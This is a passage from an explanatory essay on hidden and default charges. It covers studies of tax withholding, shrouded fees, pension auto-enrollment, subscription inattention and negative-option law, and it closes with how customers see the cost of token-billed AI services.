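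They have a reasonable explanation for the gap. The Census Bureau had filled in 57% of the escrow answers using those of nearby households, and errors like that make a simple comparison understate the effect. In a few counties with official records, the simple estimate rose substantially, though it stayed below the larger one. But counties where big out-of-state banks have many branches could differ from other counties in ways that also affect taxes. The data also compare different places at one time, so they don't show whether taxes rise in a place after escrow spreads there.

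The effect is also suspiciously large. Cabral and Hoxby calculate that a typical difference in escrow (one standard deviation) changes tax rates by 1.2 standard deviations. Escrow alone would then produce more variation in tax rates than exists, unless other influences offset it or escrow varies less than the census data suggest. In the first version of their paper, they called their method "somewhat less tidy" than an experiment.

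Cabral and Hoxby also looked for signs that residents got something for the extra tax. They found that places with more escrow did not have significantly better school results in maths or reading. They treat this as only suggestive, because schools are just one of the services property tax funds.

Laboratory evidence on voting is cleaner but more artificial. Cabral and Hoxby describe an experiment by Sausgruber and Tyran in which people earned money by trading, then voted on whether to tax the trades and share out the proceeds. When the tax was indirect, 90% of inexperienced participants voted for proposals that left them worse off, but when it was direct, 90% voted against. Participants learned somewhat over repeated votes, but real elections come years apart, so voters have fewer chances to learn this way.

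Rates do not always rise when a tax becomes less visible. Libor Dušek found no change in statutory income tax rates after American states introduced withholding, although Finkelstein notes that the states that adopted it may have been those that wanted bigger governments.

### Why competitors may not expose a hidden charge

A driver often has no good alternative to a toll bridge, and moving house to escape a property tax is expensive. Companies, however, have competitors that could win customers by pointing out a hidden charge. Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, show why those competitors might choose not to.

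Their example is a hotel room that costs $100 to provide. Guests don't think about extras such as parking and phone calls when they book, but end up paying $20 for them. For simplicity, the extras cost the hotel nothing. Competition then pushes the advertised price down to $80, because the hotel makes up the other $20 from the extras.

Suppose a rival offers rooms for $100 with free extras and warns everyone about the first hotel's charges. A guest who hears the warning can still book the $80 room and avoid the extras, perhaps by taking a taxi instead of parking. If the inconvenience is equivalent to $10, the total is $90, which is still less than the rival's $100. The warning helps the guest and hurts the first hotel, but the rival gets no new customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing."

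The result depends on how many guests are unaware of the extras. If some guests already avoid them, the hotel earns less from extras and has to charge more for the room. With the same costs as before:

| | 60% of guests unaware | 40% of guests unaware |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised room price | $88 | $92 |
| Total for an unaware guest | $108 | $112 |
| Total for an aware guest, including inconvenience | $98 | $102 |
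| Total at the honest hotel | $100 | $100 |

In the first case, aware guests stay at the hotel that hides the charge, because unaware guests are subsidising their rooms. In the second, they prefer a hotel that discloses it, so disclosure is profitable. Hotels keep the charge hidden if the unaware share of guests is larger than the cost of avoiding the extras divided by their price, which here is $10 / $20, or half. Hiding the charge also causes some waste, since aware guests go to $10 of trouble to avoid extras that cost nothing to provide.

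This argument works only if aware customers can avoid the charge fairly easily. StubHub's buyers couldn't avoid its fee without giving up the ticket, so the model doesn't explain why rival sites didn't draw attention to such fees.

AI services may be more like the hotel. Suppose a company sells a cheap subscription to a coding agent and profits from usage beyond the monthly allowance. A customer who learns this can set a spending cap and keep the cheap subscription, so a competitor with a higher flat price would gain little by warning them. In the model, a charge that is easier to avoid is also easier to keep hidden. If avoiding the extras took guests only $2 worth of effort, hotels would hide them as long as more than 10% of guests were unaware. Spending caps may therefore protect the people who set them while reducing the pressure on companies to show everyone else the cost. This is an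 inference from a theoretical model, and nobody seems to have tested it on AI services.

Gabaix and Laibson expect many hidden charges to fade as customers learn about them. They cite evidence that people pay fewer bank fees the longer they have held an account. But new customers keep arriving, existing ones forget, and companies invent new fees. Regulators can require disclosure, though Gabaix and Laibson doubt that changing the size of the fine print will achieve much. Consumer magazines can also warn people, and they don't need to win a hotel booking by doing so. An AI assistant that checked for extra fees before booking could warn its user too, at least until sellers adapted to it.

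## Did withholding weaken taxpayers' hold on government?

Since 1943, employers in the United States have had to withhold federal income tax from wages. Critics say that withholding weakened taxpayers' control over government, either because workers stopped noticing the tax or because they could no longer refuse to pay it. The evidence for the second explanation is much better.

### How withholding came back

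Congress had already tried withholding in the 1913 law that introduced the modern income tax. The economist Charlotte Twight describes in *Evolution of Federal Income Tax Withholding* (1995) how much it annoyed taxpayers. Treasury Secretary William McAdoo recommended dropping it to spare the new tax a lot of criticism, and Congress did so in 1917. Twight found only four brief mentions of this earlier attempt in thousands of pages of hearings.

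The Second World War turned the income tax from a tax on the rich into a tax on most workers. Before 1941, the government had received fewer than eight million individual returns each year, but it expected 35 million taxable returns for 1943. Under the existing rules, people paid the tax on one year's income the following year, either all at once in March or in quarterly payments. Many of the new taxpayers had small incomes and little experience of saving for a large bill.

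The Treasury presented withholding as a convenience, and for many taxpayers it probably was one. Officials also gave other reasons in the hearings, and one said of people who didn't report their income, "We cannot get those fellows unless we have the collection-at-the-source method." When a senator quoted the old joke that taxation means getting the most money with the fewest squawks, the Treasury's Randolph Paul asked him whether less squawking would allow higher tax rates.

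Officials also repeatedly said that withholding was not an additional tax. Twight objects that paying earlier costs taxpayers the interest they would have earned. She is right, though the amount is modest. At 3% interest, paying $500 one year early costs about $15.

A bigger problem was that people would have to pay two years' tax in 1943, the 1942 tax under the old rules and the 1943 tax through withholding. Beardsley Ruml, chairman of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, proposed cancelling the 1942 tax. Twight considers this idea critical to the public's acceptance of withholding but calls the cancellation a sham. Under Ruml's plan, a worker with a steady income would still pay one year's tax in 1943, as under the old system, and would save money only when the income stopped.

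Twight makes a good case that officials expected withholding to reduce resistance, but a weaker one that they wanted people to forget about the tax. In 1942 the Treasury promoted a Disney film in which Donald Duck learns that paying income tax is a privilege. More than 32 million people saw it within a few months. Twight counts the film as manipulation too, but it drew attention to the tax.

### What Friedman regretted

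The economist Milton Friedman, who later became a leading critic of big government, worked at the Treasury from 1941 to 1943 and helped design withholding. In *Best of Both Worlds*, a 1995 interview with Reason, he said the Treasury wanted taxes to pay for as much of the war as possible. Taxes had covered very little of the cost of the First World War, and prices had doubled during and after it. Friedman had "no apologies" for his part, but he called withholding a great mistake in peacetime and wished there were a way to abolish it.

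Friedman went further in his memoirs, writing that it never occurred to him at the time that he was helping to build the machinery for a government he would come to see as too large. The economist Libor Dušek quotes this passage in *Are efficient taxes responsible for big government?* (2006), a study that tests the claim.

Friedman was mainly concerned with the government's ability to collect the money, while others have emphasized psychology. Twight quotes the journalist David Brinkley, who compared withholding to selling cars on instalments. Buyers look at the monthly payment rather than the total debt, so they agree to pay more. Buchanan, by contrast, had hoped that regular instalments would keep taxpayers aware of the cost.

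Twight's argument covers both explanations. Citizens who dislike a policy have to find out about it and organise against it, and she calls the effort involved "political transaction costs." Officials have an incentive to raise these costs when they want a policy that voters might oppose. She asks readers to imagine a year without withholding, when everyone has to send a cheque for the full amount in April. Someone angry about how the government spends the money could refuse to send it. Under withholding, the employer has already handed the money over, so refusing is much harder even for a worker who knows exactly how much tax they pay.

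Similarly, a customer with a prepaid AI balance may read every charge and still be unable to hold back payment for bad work.

### What happened when states adopted it

These ideas are hard to test on the federal income tax because withholding began during a war that would have raised taxes anyway. But states introduced withholding for their own income taxes at different times, from Oregon in 1948 to North Dakota in 1987, so economists can compare states that had just adopted it with states that hadn't.

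Bagchi and Dušek (2023), in *Tax Withholding and the Size of Government*, found that withholding raised revenue by about 28%, much of it through better compliance. In *The effects of introducing withholding and third-party reporting on tax collections* (2021), the same economists had estimated that income tax revenue rose immediately and permanently by about 29%, even with tax rates unchanged. They found some evidence that far fewer people failed to file returns. Changes in the tax base or in other enforcement did not seem to explain the increase.

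Under withholding, an employer reports a worker's earnings to the government and also sends it the tax. Evidence from Costa Rica, where credit card companies withhold tax on shops' card sales, suggests that sending the tax matters by itself. In *Taxation, Information and Withholding*, Brockmeyer and Hernandez found that affected firms paid 32% more sales tax after the withholding rate doubled, even though the tax rate and the reporting rules stayed the same.

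So a large part of the extra state revenue probably came from people who had been underpaying, not from honest taxpayers who had stopped noticing what they paid. This fits Twight's point about resistance, since evading a tax is one way to resist it, but it isn't evidence that withholding led people to misjudge their taxes.

States also raised their tax rates as they introduced withholding. Bagchi and Dušek think this suggests that states adopted withholding because they needed more money, although it could look like governments taking advantage of inattention.

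Dušek's 2006 study used data from 48 states between 1944 and 1980 to try to separate the effect of withholding from the states' desire for more revenue. If income tax becomes easier to collect, a state should rely on it more and cut other taxes, such as its sales tax. Instead, revenue from other taxes rose by 3.8%. Dušek found no sign that withholding had made those taxes easier to collect, so he concluded that the states had wanted more revenue anyway. Total revenue rose by about 8%, and he attributed at most half of that to withholding.

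Dušek also estimated that withholding explained only about 9% of the growth of state income taxes over the period. It raised collections by about 24% at given tax rates, but this was a one-time increase, and these taxes kept growing for decades. He found no evidence that withholding itself led states to raise their income tax rates. Tolls, by contrast, rose faster year after year once drivers could pay electronically.

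Dušek doubts that spreading tax payments out through withholding keeps taxpayers from knowing what they pay. He also points out that a more comfortable way of paying doesn't necessarily make people willing to pay more.

But his study can't settle that question. Workers in every state had federal withholding from 1943, so any change in how they thought about income tax could have come before their own state adopted withholding. State income taxes were also small. In the year before a state adopted withholding, its tax on an extra dollar of income averaged about 1.6 cents, compared with about 23 cents for the federal tax. People might well notice a large tax less when it is withheld from their wages, without changing their minds about a much smaller one.

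### When the payslip overstates the tax

Withholding can also make a tax look heavier than it is. In Germany, married couples can shift some of the withholding from one spouse to the other, which changes both payslips but not the income tax the couple owes for the year. Most couples move some of the husband's withholding to the wife, who usually earns less, because that reduces the total withheld each month. A married woman therefore tends to have more tax withheld than a married man with the same salary.

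Bayer, Simon and Wegmann (2025), in *Withheld from Working More*, studied a 2010 German reform that cut withholding for some married women more than for others, without creating any difference in their final tax. They used records for all German taxpayers from 2006 to 2018. Eight years after the reform, the women whose withholding had fallen more were earning more, with an elasticity of 0.14.

If women keep 10% more of each extra euro after withholding, their earnings rise by about 1.4%, an elasticity of about 0.14. For example, a woman who earns an extra €100 takes home 10% more of it if the amount withheld falls from €40 to €34, because she keeps €66 instead of €60. The response is smaller than in studies of changes in the income tax itself, which have found elasticities of 0.2 to 0.8. But if people understand the system and couples share their money, the response to withholding should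 be close to zero.

Many people don't understand withholding. In a survey of 506 married and employed Germans, more than 80% wrongly thought that the way a couple divides its withholding affects the final tax bill. A woman who goes by her payslip may therefore underestimate how much she would gain by working more, and her husband could overestimate his own gain.

Confusion may not be the whole explanation, though. Among couples who had shifted withholding to the wife, 47% had no joint bank account, and 72% of those had the tax refund paid to the husband. A woman in this position might understand the tax and correctly expect extra work to bring her little money of her own. The survey doesn't show how much of the effect comes from each cause.

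American employers usually withhold too much as well. Bayer and colleagues report that about 30% of withheld tax goes back to taxpayers as refunds, even though workers can adjust their withholding at any time. They cite a 2012 study by Damon Jones, who found that inertia largely explains why people don't reduce it. Other economists have suggested that some workers use withholding to make themselves save or to guard against an unexpected tax bill. If Jones is right, over-withholding is a poor guide to what a worker wants.

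Many Americans also now get a refund each spring instead of the single large bill that Buchanan described, and this might make government look cheaper.

### Does paying a tax make people demand more?

Even if withholding makes people notice their taxes less, it weakens accountability only if noticing a tax makes people demand more of government. Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, assumes this link when he argues that withholding dilutes Americans' sense of participation and oversight. The experiments that come closest to testing the link took place in poorer countries. Most tested whether people watch tax money more carefully than money from sources such as oil or foreign aid.

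For *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (2012), the political scientist Laura Paler ran an experiment with 1,863 adults in 93 villages in Blora, Indonesia. The district got most of its money from the central government and expected much more from oil and gas. Canvassers visited people at home and paid them to take part. Participants divided this money among cards for household expenses such as clothes and education. The canvasser then took a simulated tax from some of them and used a board to show where the district's money came from.

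| | Tax group | Windfall group |
|---|---|---|
| Received for taking part | 14,000 rupiah (about $1.40) | 10,000 rupiah |
| Paid in simulated tax | 4,000 | 0 |
| Kept | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| District budget shown on the board | 4,000 from taxes, 6,000 from other sources | 8,000 from transfers, oil and similar sources, 2,000 from others |

Both groups ended up with the same amount of money and saw a district budget of the same size. They then answered a survey and received a postcard on which they could tell the district government either that they were satisfied or that it should do a better job. To send it, they had to take it to a local mailbox within 24 hours, a walk of about ten minutes on average.

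People in the tax group were 5 percentage points more likely to be willing to monitor the budget and 6 points more likely to use the postcard to complain. But they were no more likely to return a postcard, and the survey showed no increase in political participation. The tax seems to have made people more critical but not more active.

Canvassers also told about half of the participants how the district spent its budget, including that only around 30% went directly on programmes and services for citizens. This raised by 44 percentage points the share who thought the government was doing worse than they had believed. The effect was about the same in the tax and windfall groups. Paler had expected people to react more strongly to waste if they had just paid a tax, but the information led to at least as much political action in the windfall group.

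About 93% of the participants said their household had paid at least one tax in the past year, so the experiment doesn't really compare taxpayers with people who pay no tax. The exercise mostly changed how much participants thought about taxes and how much of the budget they believed taxes paid for. Paler's survey evidence suggests that the belief about the budget was what mattered, because it made people feel that the money was theirs. But the tax group experienced both the payment and the message about the budget, so the experiment can't cleanly separate their effects.

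Loomas and colleagues later reran the data and code behind the published version, Paler's *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), and reproduced seven of the eight claims they checked. This checks the calculations but doesn't show whether the results would be the same in another district.

### Holding the money first

Paler's exercise is almost the reverse of withholding. Participants received the money and planned how to spend it before giving any of it up. She designed it this way to strengthen their feeling that the money was theirs, since people usually mind losing money they have more than never getting it.

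The political scientist Lucy Martin, who has run laboratory experiments with simulated taxes, used this tendency to explain why taxpayers might demand more from their leaders. If the explanation is right, withholding should make people less demanding, because workers never hold the money taken in tax. An experiment could test this by taking the 4,000 rupiah before participants received anything, but Paler's had no such group.

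Other researchers have changed only what people know. Brandon de la Cuesta and colleagues used survey experiments to draw people's attention to the share of government revenue that comes from taxes. Alvarado and colleagues (2024) ran a survey experiment in Peruvian districts that receive fees from mining. They varied whether the district's money came from local taxes or mining fees, and how strongly people felt it belonged to them, but kept the budget the same size. It was easier to give people a sense of ownership over taxes than over mining money, but people who knew little about their taxes were less likely to feel it. This partly supports the idea that a tax has to be noticeable before it can make people feel entitled to a say.

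### Being able to refuse

The strongest evidence that taxation leads to political action comes from Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2016 the provincial government began its first citywide campaign to collect property tax from ordinary residents. It randomly chose which of the city's 356 neighbourhoods its collectors would visit. The collectors went door to door, registered each owner, wrote a tax number on the wall of the house, and asked for the tax on the spot. In the other neighbourhoods, owners were still supposed to pay at the tax ministry, and almost nobody did.

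Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020) found that the campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1% to 11.6%. The campaign also made residents about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, an increase of 31%. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income, counting transport and lost time. Weigel measured participation an average of eight months after the collectors' visits and found no sign that the effect was fading.

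Martin's explanation implies that people who paid should have taken part more than those who didn't, but Weigel found no such difference. In the neighbourhoods that collectors visited, participants tended to be people whom the collectors had registered but who hadn't paid. At the meetings, many residents offered to pay in future if they got better services or more say in how the government was run. One complained that the government did nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?"

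This looks more like bargaining than like a reaction to losing money. Weigel thought it unlikely that the visits caused the increase simply by making tax more salient, partly because of what people said at the meetings. However, some people who had already paid took part too, even though they couldn't threaten to withhold the money. The campaign may also have convinced people that the government was more capable than they had thought, and therefore more worth trying to influence. The comparison between payers and non-payers is less reliable than the main result, because the government chose neighbourhoods at random but people decided for themselves whether to pay.

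If bargaining is the main reason, it matters a great deal whether people can refuse to pay. Most property owners in Kananga knew about the tax and could get away with not paying it, so they had something to offer the government in return for better services. An American employee may know about income tax too, since the payslip shows the amount, but the employer has already sent the money, so the employee can't bargain with it. A clearer payslip wouldn't change that. Employees can still vote, but the Kananga experiment doesn't show how much withholding affects how they vote.

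Kananga is also unusual because most residents had never faced a formal tax before. The International Centre for Tax and Development (ICTD) notes that the experiment can't show whether people keep demanding more from the government once they get used to tax collectors, or how they would react if enforcement became slightly stricter. American workers, by contrast, have had federal tax withheld from their pay since 1943.

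## Has a person who was enrolled automatically agreed to pay?

A person who was enrolled automatically has not necessarily agreed to pay. Someone who stays in the plan may want it, may not care either way, or may never have noticed the charge, and the payment records look the same in all three cases. Economists have learned something about which explanation applies by watching what people do when the default changes, first with workplace pensions and more recently with subscriptions.

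### Pensions that start by default

Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company's 401(k), a retirement plan that workers pay into from their wages. Until April 1998, new employees had to sign up to join. After that, the company enrolled them unless they objected. It set their contribution at 3% of pay and put the money in a low-risk money market fund. By June 1999, 86% of the employees hired in the year after the change were in the plan, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before, who had worked there longer.

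The default also determined how much most of them saved. About three quarters of the participants hired under the new system contributed exactly 3%, a rate that only about one in eight participants in the earlier group had picked. Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as advice. An employee who remembers the plan but assumes the company has worked out the right rate hasn't really chosen 3%. That trust was probably misplaced, since 3% of pay in a money market fund won't cover much of a retirement.

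Results like these helped make automatic enrollment popular with governments. Britain and New Zealand have introduced it nationally, and American law now requires it in most new 401(k) plans. But participation soon after hiring is a poor predictor of how much people end up saving.

In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), Choi, Laibson and colleagues studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrollment, automatic yearly increases in the contribution rate, or both, between 2005 and 2011. The changes applied only to new employees, so they could compare 62,430 people hired in the year after with 55,937 hired in the year before. When they extrapolated from the first year and assumed that 85% of employees accept automatic increases, as an earlier study had found, they estimated that the policies raised saving by 2.6% of income. When they used employees' actual behavior over several years, the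 estimate was 0.6%. For someone earning $50,000, that is $300 a year instead of $1,300.

Much of the early gap closes because people who have to sign up themselves eventually do, and they raise their contributions faster than people who started at the default. Many employees also leave before they are entitled to keep all of the employer's contributions. When people leave, 42% of the money in their accounts comes out as cash, though not always by choice, because employers can close accounts of less than $1,000.

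Far fewer than 85% of employees accepted the automatic increases. Across 21 plans, 43% let the first increase go through and only 29% let the third. In plans run by the investment company Vanguard, acceptance is around 60%. Choi and colleagues suggest that the dates of the increases may have been more salient to the employees in their sample. Even at Vanguard's higher rates, the effect at the firms with automatic increases would be only about 1% of income.

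Nine firms is a small sample, and the calculation assumes that people who leave join another employer with the same kind of plan and behave the same way there. But the main reasons for the smaller effect, such as cashing out, also appear in data on millions of other savers.

Saving more in a pension also does little good if workers borrow to make up for it. In *Borrowing to Save?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2022) studied the US Army's policy of automatically enrolling newly hired civilian employees at 3% of income. Four years after hiring, the policy had raised total contributions by 4.1% of a year's salary. It had not significantly changed credit scores or debt other than car loans and first mortgages.

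The doubts concern the exceptions. Beshears and colleagues reported a significant rise in car loans in a 2017 draft. They reported no significant increase in a later draft, but in the published version they mention a possible rise in first-mortgage balances in foreclosure. Car loans pay for cars, so extra car debt doesn't make a family poorer by the same amount. Still, a worker who borrows because the down payment went into a pension pays interest in order to save.

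For most workers, then, this default seems to do modest good and little harm, but that doesn't settle whether they agreed to it.

### Subscriptions that renew by default

A pension contribution still belongs to the worker, but a subscription fee goes to the seller, who gains if the customer forgets about it. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) estimates the size of that gain using cases where a bank replaces a customer's payment card. The seller usually can't charge the new card until the customer enters its details, so a subscription that would otherwise renew ends if the customer does nothing.

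The study used records from a large American card network for ten services, including entertainment, security and newspapers. In an ordinary month, about 2% of a service's original subscribers left. In the two months around a card replacement, about 8% left each month. Spending on groceries and gas returned fully to normal after the replacement, so people don't appear to have simply switched to another card.

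To work out what this is worth to sellers, Einav and colleagues assumed that people reconsider a subscription each month with probability λ (lambda). λ is different from θ, which measures how strongly people respond to a charge. A λ of 1 means that a subscriber cancels as soon as the service is no longer worth its price. The estimates averaged 0.18 and ranged from 0.045 to 0.50 across services.

Someone who permanently loses interest in a service that costs $15 a month will make, on average, (1 − λ)/λ unwanted payments before they cancel. That is one payment if λ is 0.5, about 4.6 payments ($68) if λ is 0.18, and about 21 payments ($318) if λ is 0.045.

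Inattention raised revenue by an average of 87% over what services would earn if subscribers reconsidered every month. The increase was 14% for one service and 230% for another. For a service with the average increase, almost half of revenue would come from inattention.

Some of these customers may know that they are paying but keep putting off cancelling. Einav and colleagues also estimated a model in which everyone is attentive but cancelling and renewing take effort. It fits the data nearly as well and gives an even larger average increase in revenue, 120%. They can't separate the two explanations with card records, but they suspect that inattention matters more, partly because in a survey, nearly 90% of consumers underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions.

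The estimates treat prices and who signs up as fixed. In an experiment with a European newspaper, Klaus Miller, Navdeep Sahni and Avner Strulov-Shlain found that fewer people signed up when the subscription would renew automatically than when it would end by itself. So some people foresee that they will forget to cancel, and don't sign up. Sellers might also raise their prices if they could no longer count on forgetful customers. Both effects would make the true gain from inertia smaller than 87%.

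### When silence counts as agreement

People sometimes agree by saying nothing. In *Tacit Consent and Political Obligation* (1976), the philosopher A. John Simmons imagines a chairman who announces that the next board meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks whether anyone objects. Nobody speaks. The members have agreed, because they understood what he was asking, had a clear chance to object, could have done so easily, and wouldn't have suffered much for it.

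This suggests that a person consents to a recurring charge only if they know the cost, are free to refuse it, and have a workable way to stop paying later. Withholding doesn't meet these conditions, mainly because workers can't refuse it.

The case for consent is stronger with workplace pensions. Employees can opt out before the first payment and can usually stop later, though they can't easily get back what they have already paid in, and they may lose the employer's contribution. In Britain, the minimum default contribution rose from 2% to 8% of income without a significant increase in opt-outs. That may overstate how widely workers agreed to the higher rate, because the employer's part, which they would lose by opting out, also rose, from 1% to 3%. A worker who stays for that money has a good reason, so it seems fair to count staying as consent. It is much less clear that the same worker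 would have agreed to 8% without the employer's money.

The cost is hard to know when a charge has no end date. Someone who accepts a charge of $15 a month has agreed to the first payment and presumably to several more, but it would be odd to say they had agreed to pay $540 over three years for a service they stopped using in the second month. Branden Jenkins's automatic refills had the same problem. An agent that asks before every purchase avoids this, as long as its user reads the requests.

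Agreement doesn't depend on whether the charge is good for the payer. An employer can put people into an excellent pension without their consent, and people can freely agree to a gym membership they will never use. A default that serves the payer is easier to defend than one that serves the seller, but its benefits don't show that the payer agreed to it.

### Wanting it, not minding it, or not noticing

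If people stay enrolled because they endorse the charge, they should also sign up when they have to make the choice themselves. Many workers do so for pensions in general. Gabriel Carroll and colleagues, in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), studied a company that had required new employees to say whether they wanted to join its 401(k). Enrollment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees who did nothing stayed out. These employees had chosen to join, so a good part of the low participation under the opt-in system came from people who wanted to save but hadn't got around to signing up.

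Automatically enrolled employees don't seem to endorse the details, though. Hardly anyone at the company Madrian and Shea studied chose to save 3% of their pay in a money market fund before that became the default. An employee there might truthfully say they agreed to save for retirement, but not that they agreed to save that amount in that fund.

Subscriptions do worse on the same test. In *Discussion*, a set of slides on the card study, Strulov-Shlain concludes that many subscribers, perhaps most, would not sign up again if their subscription suddenly ended. This may be slightly unfair to the sellers, because entering new card details takes effort too, and some people who let a subscription lapse may have liked it, but not enough to look for their card.

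Indifference is also a plausible explanation for much pension behaviour. In a model by the economist Taha Choukhmane, joining or leaving a plan, or changing the contribution rate, is as much trouble to a worker as losing $250. That trouble, together with frequent job changes and employer contributions that workers only gradually earn the right to keep, is enough to explain why new employees do nothing whether or not they are enrolled automatically. They can save more later, so a few years at the wrong rate don't matter much.

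An indifferent worker hasn't exactly agreed to pay, but doesn't have much of a grievance either. A seller has a weaker excuse for charging customers who don't object. A customer may reasonably decide that $3 isn't worth an evening on hold with customer service, but the seller may have caused the long wait.

People who haven't noticed a charge should react when something draws their attention to it. The jump in cancellations after card replacements fits this, though it also fits the explanation based on effort. Pension savers seem more aware of what they contribute. Most employees in Choi and colleagues' 21 plans did not accept the first automatic increase, which suggests that many knew it was coming. The other 43% accepted it, and this is somewhat better evidence of agreement than keeping a contribution that never changes, because they were at least likelier to have had a reminder.

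The three readings can also apply to one person at different times. Someone might sign up for a film service because they want it, keep it for a while because they don't mind, and then forget that it exists. Asking only whether they consented at the start leaves out the two later stages.

How much a customer uses a service is probably the best practical clue to which stage they have reached. Someone who watches films every evening is unlikely to have forgotten the service. Einav and colleagues suggest that sellers of digital goods could have to ask for active renewal only if an account has been dormant for some time, which would spare active users the extra step.

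### Telling people that the default is there to influence them

Experiments mostly find that telling people about a default doesn't weaken its effect. This is evidence against the objection that defaults work only because people are unaware of them.

George Loewenstein and colleagues, in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document about the medical care they would want if they became too ill to decide. Some forms had care aimed at comfort already selected, and others had care aimed at prolonging life. The researchers told some participants about the default beforehand, and told others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The default still affected choices in both groups.

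Hendrik Bruns and colleagues found much the same with real money in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018). Participants in a laboratory could contribute to reducing carbon emissions, and they gave more when a default amount was set. The default's effect did not change significantly when participants were told that it might influence them, what it was for, or both.

This is partly reassuring, since an employer who wants people to save doesn't need to hide the default. But people who know about a default and stay with it haven't necessarily agreed. Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Ruth Pogacar ran seven experiments for *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (2016). Disclosing a default changed how fair people thought it was but didn't make it less influential. They argue that a default leads people to think mostly of reasons in its favour, and that a warning doesn't teach them how to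 correct for this. Asking people to state their preference between the options did weaken the default.

So a seller could look more honest, and still sell about as much, by admitting that the box is ticked in advance to increase sales. Making people choose for themselves would do more to ensure consent than the admission would.

These experiments involved single decisions in artificial settings, and a default may work differently when the same payment leaves someone's account every month for years. Telling people about a default when they sign up also can't do much to stop them from forgetting it later.

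### What the law requires

American regulators call these offers negative options, meaning the seller treats a customer's silence as acceptance. In October 2024, the FTC finalised a "click to cancel" rule that would have made nearly every kind of subscription easier to cancel. Business groups sued, and in July 2025, just before the rule would have taken full effect, a federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds. The FTC had skipped a required preliminary analysis of the rule's costs and benefits, as Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur* explains.

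The FTC then went back to its 1973 rule, which covers only plans where a seller sends something like a book of the month and bills anyone who doesn't reject it in time (Steptoe, 2026). In March 2026 it started over with a request for comments. According to Regulatory Oversight, the FTC included no draft rule in the request and asked whether the country needed a new one. Comments closed on 13 April (Gibson Dunn, 2026), and the FTC does not appear to have proposed a rule by early December.

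Other laws still apply. The main federal law for online sales is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA). It requires sellers to disclose the terms clearly before taking billing details, to get the customer's express informed consent, and to provide a simple way to stop the charges. These requirements are close to the conditions for consent above. Many states have their own laws on renewals, and since 1 October 2026 New York City has required companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up (TechSpot, 2026).

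Easy cancellation mostly helps people who have already noticed that they are paying. If Einav and colleagues are right that inattention is the bigger problem, a simple cancel button leaves most of the problem in place. They estimate that making customers actively renew every six months would remove 45% of the extra revenue that sellers get from inattention. It would also cut off some people who want the service but miss the renewal message, which might be a nuisance with films and more serious with a home alarm.

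In the largest recent case, the FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled tens of millions of people in its Prime membership without their consent and had made it hard for them to cancel. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and up to $1.5 billion in refunds. It had paid customers more than $845 million by September 2026, according to Lake's *Amazon is cutting checks to millions of customers*.

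The settlement relies partly on how much customers used Prime, because nobody can establish what millions of people had in mind. It covers people who joined through the sign-up pages that the FTC had challenged, or who tried and failed to cancel online, but only if they used few of the benefits. The original limit was fewer than ten benefits in a year, and a revised order that a court approved in September 2026 raised it to 20, which made millions more people eligible. Usage is a rough test of consent, because a customer can order a parcel every fortnight without realising that they pay for Prime, or rarely use the service and still be happy to pay for it.

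The revised order also raised the maximum refund from $51 to $200, but customers will get the extra money only if the refunds people accept by February 2027 total less than a set amount. Customers no longer have to file a claim, though they do have to cash the cheque or accept the electronic payment, which expires after 60 days.

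## What can people see of what an AI service charges them?

People who pay by the token can usually see how many tokens the company billed and what those tokens cost, but only after the work is done. They often can't read most of the text they paid for, and they have no good way to check the count.

### Why nobody knows the price beforehand

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge separately for the text a customer sends (input) and the text the model writes (output). *Tokalator* (Farajijobehdar, Köseoğlu Sarı et al., 2026) lists prices for Claude Opus 4.6 of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The customer can keep the input short, but the model determines the length of the output. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath, 2025) points out that nobody knows the true cost of a request until the model has finished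 responding.

Asking for an answer of a particular length controls the cost only roughly. Alavi and colleagues asked an older OpenAI model, GPT-4-Turbo, to explain "earthing" in 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300 tokens. The answers were 118, 152, 211, 237 and 306 tokens long. Customers can also set a hard limit on output, which caps the cost but may cut an answer off partway through.

Long conversations are more likely to cause surprise bills, because the software typically resends the whole conversation to the model with every new message. If each exchange adds k tokens, a conversation of T exchanges uses about k × T(T + 1)/2 input tokens, excluding any fixed instructions. At 1,000 tokens per exchange and $5 per million tokens, ten exchanges cost about 28 cents and a hundred cost about $25, roughly ninety times as much. Discounts for resent text reduce these costs, but a developer whose first hour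 with a coding agent was cheap could still badly underestimate the cost of a weekend like Branden Jenkins's.

Coding tools also send text the developer never typed. In a survey of 50 developers by Farajijobehdar and colleagues, files of standing instructions and irrelevant open tabs came up as major unseen uses of tokens. These costs are closer to being overlooked than hidden. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a command that shows a session's cost so far, but the developer has to think to type it.

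### Please and thank you

The tone of a request can affect the bill. Alavi and colleagues took real requests from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4-Turbo make the polite ones non-polite and the non-polite ones polite. "Find me a stevia-free chocolate protein powder" counted as non-polite, so the study didn't compare politeness with rudeness. They kept the 15,961 pairs that differed by at most five tokens and sent both versions to the model.

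Answers to the polite requests averaged 483 tokens, and answers to the others averaged 496. After adjusting for request length, the difference was about 14 tokens. When 401 people rated a sample of the answers, their ratings showed no significant difference in quality.

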